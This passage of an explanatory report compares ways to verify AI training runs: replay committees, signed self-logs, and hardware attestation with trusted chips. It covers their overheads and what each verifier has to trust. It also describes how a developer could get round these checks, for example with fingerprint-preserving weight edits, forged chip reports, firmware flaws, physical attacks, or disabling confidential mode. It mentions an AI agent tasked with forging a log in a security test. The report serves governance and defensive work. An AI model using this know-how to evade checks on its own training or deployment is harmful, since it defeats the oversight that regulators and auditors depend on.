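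With a committee of five, random replay of 5% of the run and intervals of 2,000 steps, verification added 14.3% overhead to a million fine-tuning steps. That is surprisingly low if each member replays 5%, since together they would repeat a quarter of the steps. The fine-tuning changed only 25 million of the model's weights. Saving every 2,000 steps took 46 gigabytes, while saving every step would have taken 91 terabytes. The designers calculate that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take over 1,100 times as much storage and add 4.75 times as much computation.

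Most cheating in a single interval would escape a 5% audit, so the trainer pays a deposit that it loses if it fails an audit. The payment and deposit together must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm. If those chances are 5% and 0.5%, a trainer who saves $10 by cheating needs at least $222 at stake. Deposits suit a company that might cut corners to save money, but a developer that expected to make $100 million from secretly training on patient records would need about $2 billion at stake.

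The guarantee holds only if most of the committee is honest, the trainer cares mainly about money, and someone measures the limits honestly. The committee also sees the data. *OVIG* claims to catch only deviations that change the gradient by more than the limits allow, and it does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state.

### Letting the trainer check itself

The trainer's own machines could also do the committee's work, as in Liu and Sharma's logging system from the previous section. A small program runs alongside the training, records a fingerprint of every update, and immediately replays a random 1% of the updates. The verifier then checks the signed log and confirms that the finished model matches the last entry, which doesn't require GPUs.

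The fingerprint has to be fast to compute, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a narrow matrix of fixed random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. Suppose a row of weights is (2, 5, 1) and the fixed column is (1, 2, 3). The product is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. Changing one weight changes the product, so a cheater has to change at least two to keep it at 15, for example by making the row (4, 4, 1). With 100 columns, the cheater would have to change at least 101 weights in the row to keep all 100 products the same.

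A change that preserves the fingerprint must therefore affect many weights, which makes it easier to find. When the program replays an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's. This check usually catches a cheater who has changed most of the model, but it would almost never catch a change to 101 weights out of 2 billion. It is doubtful, though, that a cheater could gain much from so small a change. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-weight model to behave differently on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, but they could not do so without also damaging its behaviour on ordinary texts.

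The log also contains fingerprints of every short passage in the training data. An auditor with a copy of a patient record can compute the same fingerprints and search the log for them, though a rewritten record would not match. Training on data missing from the log would make the replayed update differ from the recorded one, but the system replays only 1% of updates. It would catch a developer who used undeclared records in 460 updates 99% of the time, and one who used them in ten updates about 10% of the time.

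The system depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to keep the trainer from extracting the signing keys, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. They tested this by giving an AI agent eight hours to produce a false log, and it failed. They say this was not a full security audit, and a developer hiding a frontier model could spend far more than eight hours. They also describe a version in which a cryptographic proof replaces the disguise, but their speed measurements are for the disguised program.

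### The price of avoiding a proof

None of the four systems costs much more than repeating the training.

| System | Extra computation | Model in the cost test | Whom or what the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training 1.2–1.4 times as long, plus a full re-run if someone complains | 117 million weights | One honest auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | A second full run, with both runs 67% slower | 1 billion weights | One honest trainer |
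| *OVIG* | 14.3% | 4 billion weights, of which 25 million change | Most of a committee, and the measured limits |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% | 2 billion weights | A disguised program on the trainer's machine |

If both parties have the same GPUs and the slowdown stays at 1.6 to 8.2%, training a model and then re-running all of the training costs 2.03 to 2.16 times as much as ordinary training. For a $100 million model, that adds $103 million to $116 million, compared with at least $7.2 billion for a full proof at FlashProve's factor. Nobody has tested any of these systems on a run with thousands of GPUs.

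Replay has few drawbacks for a customer who pays a service to fine-tune a model. The customer already has the data and usually receives the weights. A second service can repeat the work on rented GPUs.

A frontier developer would lose much more. A second trainer for the Llama 3.1 run would need its own 16,384 H100s, so the only candidates would be other large AI companies and perhaps governments. The second trainer would have to receive the full training data and would end up with a copy of the model. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor its weights.

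Baker and colleagues propose running the replays on a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and guard together, so that the verifier sees only whether the checks passed. Replaying 1% of the Llama run while it was in progress would have needed about 160 GPUs. Rival governments would find it difficult to agree that the cluster contains no hidden way to copy the weights or falsify the result.

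## Signatures from trusted hardware

In hardware attestation, the chips that run the training sign a statement of what they ran. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof and, unlike replay, lets the developer keep its data and weights secret.

### How a chip signs a report

The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the machine's other software cannot read or change. On a server this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The server's owner can start the virtual machine or shut it down but doesn't have the encryption key. NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs have a similar mode, called confidential computing, in which they encrypt the data they exchange with the processor.

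Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, attested the training of language models on an Intel server with one H100. The process has six steps:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer fixes a secret signing key in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key in its GPUs dates from the factory, and no software ever sees it.
2. **Measurement.** When the server starts the virtual machine, Intel's built-in software hashes the program it loads.
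3. **GPU check.** The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and obtains a signed report on the GPU's firmware (its built-in software) and settings.
4. **Training.** The program hashes its inputs, trains the model and hashes the result.
5. **Report.** The program passes these hashes to the processor with a random number that came with the request. The processor adds the hash of the program, and a separate Intel component signs the whole report.
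6. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificate and compares the program's hash with the one it expects. The random number shows that the report is not an old one. NVIDIA supplies the values that the GPU's report should contain.

Signing took about a second in the tests. Anyone with the manufacturers' certificates can check the report, so the developer doesn't have to repeat anything for a new verifier.

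### What a report on training can tie together

For training from scratch, Chantasantitam and colleagues include hashes of the model's architecture, the training settings, the dataset, the finished model and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For fine-tuning, they add the hash of the base model. Because the list for training from scratch leaves out the starting weights, the verifier has to read the program and confirm that it generates those weights itself. Otherwise, the developer could start from a model trained on the patient records.

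The dataset is usually too large for protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the server's owner could change them after the program had hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the program uses it, multiply the hashes together, and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 11 and three records whose hashes are 3, 5 and 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5, whatever order the records are read in. If the owner changes the second record so that its hash is 6, the remainder becomes 6. The program also hashes each record's position, so swapping two records changes the result.

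This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of the Llama 3.1 run, that would be about 10,000 hours on one processor core, which is negligible beside 30 million GPU-hours. In the tests, training GPT-2 with 124 million weights took 6% longer with this method, and almost no longer when the dataset fitted in protected memory. LoRA fine-tuning of models with 4 to 8 billion weights took 0.1 to 2% longer. These figures don't include the overhead of confidential mode itself.

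Reports link together the way proofs of successive steps do. A chain could run from data cleaning through training to a single answer from the finished model.

Linking reports from many machines is harder. Each server could produce a report covering its own share of the data, and the verifier could multiply the dataset hashes into one. Each server would also have to check the reports of the servers that send it gradients, because one unattested server could corrupt the weights on every server. The Llama run used 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a single GPU and leave distributed training to later research.

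Attestation has an advantage when a developer denies using a hospital's patient records, because a program in the protected environment could compare the committed dataset with the records and sign the result without showing either party the other's data. The comparison would still miss rewritten records.

The developer could also turn confidential mode off and train on the records without any report. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with secure boot, which lets a chip load only approved system software. That software could log everything the chip runs, so the developer could not leave a report out. Someone would still have to count the chips, and the software would have to detect disguised weights and data.

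### Attested tests of a finished model

Attestation can also produce outcome evidence. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its test questions, and both send the encrypted files to a protected environment. A program there runs the test and publishes a signed report containing the score and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This setup prevents the developer from training on the questions and the auditor from copying the model.

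The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The protection slowed the model by about 10%, and most of the remaining cost came from renting a larger machine and not using a GPU. Baker and colleagues also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

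### What confidential mode costs

Early measurements suggested that confidential mode slowed training on several GPUs considerably. In each training step, the GPUs add up their gradients by passing pieces of them around a ring, and in confidential mode every GPU has to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the pieces. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 1,704 such operations per step for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs. NVIDIA had not released software for confidential training across several GPUs, so they simulated the encryption with their own code on H100s. Sending fewer, larger pieces removed most of the slowdown.

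NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one server with confidential mode on and off. With it on, the computation inside each GPU ran at almost full speed, and the extra training time went to communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, although NVIDIA also reports up to 98% of normal speed for inference.

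The overhead for inference depends heavily on the software and the job. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an overhead below 10% for an H100, similar to that of protected processors without a GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger overhead when the GPU repeatedly loaded different models, because each model had to pass through encryption.

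| Work | Hardware | Effect of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, average of six models | Four H100s, imitated encryption | 8.7 times as long | Lee and colleagues |
| Training, GPT-2 XL | Four H100s, imitated encryption | 41.6 times as long, or 3 times after tuning | Lee and colleagues |
| Training, dense model, 41 billion weights | Eight B200s (Blackwell) | 13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
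| Training, mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion weights | Eight B200s | 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | One to eight B200s | Up to about 3% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, changing models | One H100 | 31–41% lower throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

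None of these studies measured training across several servers, which every frontier run needs. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data must pass through the processor. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this encrypted route carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network link can carry 50. The 11 to 13% figure is therefore probably too low for a frontier run on today's machines. Intel plans a feature called TDX Connect that should help with these transfers, but has given no date for it.

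### What the verifier trusts

A cheater could forge a signed report with the key from one genuine chip, or by exploiting a flaw that lets them change the protected program, whereas forging a cryptographic proof would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

The verifier has to trust several parties, starting with the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and so could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that verifiers can choose which report to believe. They add that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the systems is enough to leak the model.

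The firmware also has to be free of exploitable flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. A manufacturer can often correct firmware with an update, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues report that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products by attacking them.

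Even with sound hardware, an ordinary report describes the program only as it was at the start. An attacker who exploited a bug in a library such as PyTorch could replace the weights after the program had hashed them, and the report would look the same. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, address this with a monitor that checks the program's writes to memory as it runs and records any violation in the signed report. They found that requests to a decision tree took 1.07 times as long on average with the monitor, and requests to a small neural network 2.13 times as long, but they haven't tried it on training. A developer under suspicion may also have written the program and could leave such a bug in it deliberately, so the verifier needs to inspect the code.

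Relying on these signatures also means trusting the physical security of the machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers with physical access to a server have broken the two companies' protections, and that both companies responded that such attacks fall outside their threat models.

### A cloud customer and a rival state

That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents a server. A cloud provider that opened its own machines to steal data would risk its business and a lawsuit, and both sides already buy from the same chip makers. When training is being verified, the party under suspicion often owns the chips and has months alone with them. If that party is a state, it also has intelligence agencies and laboratories, and it can order companies to cooperate.

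The manufacturer's nationality matters too. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to trust NVIDIA never to certify a false report for an American developer, even under government pressure. American inspectors would need the same trust in Huawei, which has announced its own confidential mode. Baker and colleagues think that disclosing chip designs extensively and checking that the finished chips match them might address this.

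Foreign users also depend on decisions by governments and chipmakers that they can't influence. The US Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes doing this with a firmware update and timed signals to trusted servers. Intel will drop SGX, an older kind of protected environment, after its next generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX currently uses an SGX environment to sign its reports, so Intel will need another way to sign them.

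### Use it now, or rule it out?

Supporters of attestation argue that nothing else is fast enough. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue this against zero-knowledge proofs, and their argument holds even for a prover as efficient as FlashProve. If attestation slowed training by 13%, it would add $13 million to a $100 million run, compared with at least $7.2 billion for a full proof and $103 million or more for a complete replay. Of the methods that hide the weights and data from the verifier, only attestation would let a developer cover every step of a large run with hardware already on sale.

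Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the trusted hardware designs, which makes attestation a liability for an international agreement that cannot rely on any one company's supply chain. Yet their own sampled-proof design would let early users replace the auditor's network device with a network card that signs its own reports, which they accept is weaker against a well-resourced cheater.

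The objection is convincing against a treaty that relies on signed reports alone. It is much weaker for a customer checking a fine-tuning service, or for a regulator whose courts have power over the developer and the chip maker. A treaty could still combine attestation with other checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat those too. Baker and colleagues count attestation as one of six layers of verification, alongside measures such as whistleblower programmes.

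### Chips built for verification

A separate security chip could avoid some of these problems. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a secure enclosure. It would check what the AI chip does, and its owners could update the rules it enforces. Because it doesn't train the model, it can be slower and simpler than an AI chip, which makes it easier to secure. Rival states could inspect the open design before relying on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a modest first target, the number of operations a training run used.

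*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends different hardware for domestic and international rules. Regulators could soon use counters already in AI chips to enforce domestic rules on cooperative companies, while international agreements would need the enclosed processors.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It gives two to five years for new, more secure chips, including the time to replace most of the old ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect six to ten years, which also covers specification, formal checking of the design and certification. They think an open design would take longer, since governments would have to agree on it. Comparing the six to ten years with their three-year estimate for sampled proofs exaggerates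 the difference in speed, because the three years end at a deployable prototype, while the six to ten run until the hardware is in place across whole clusters.
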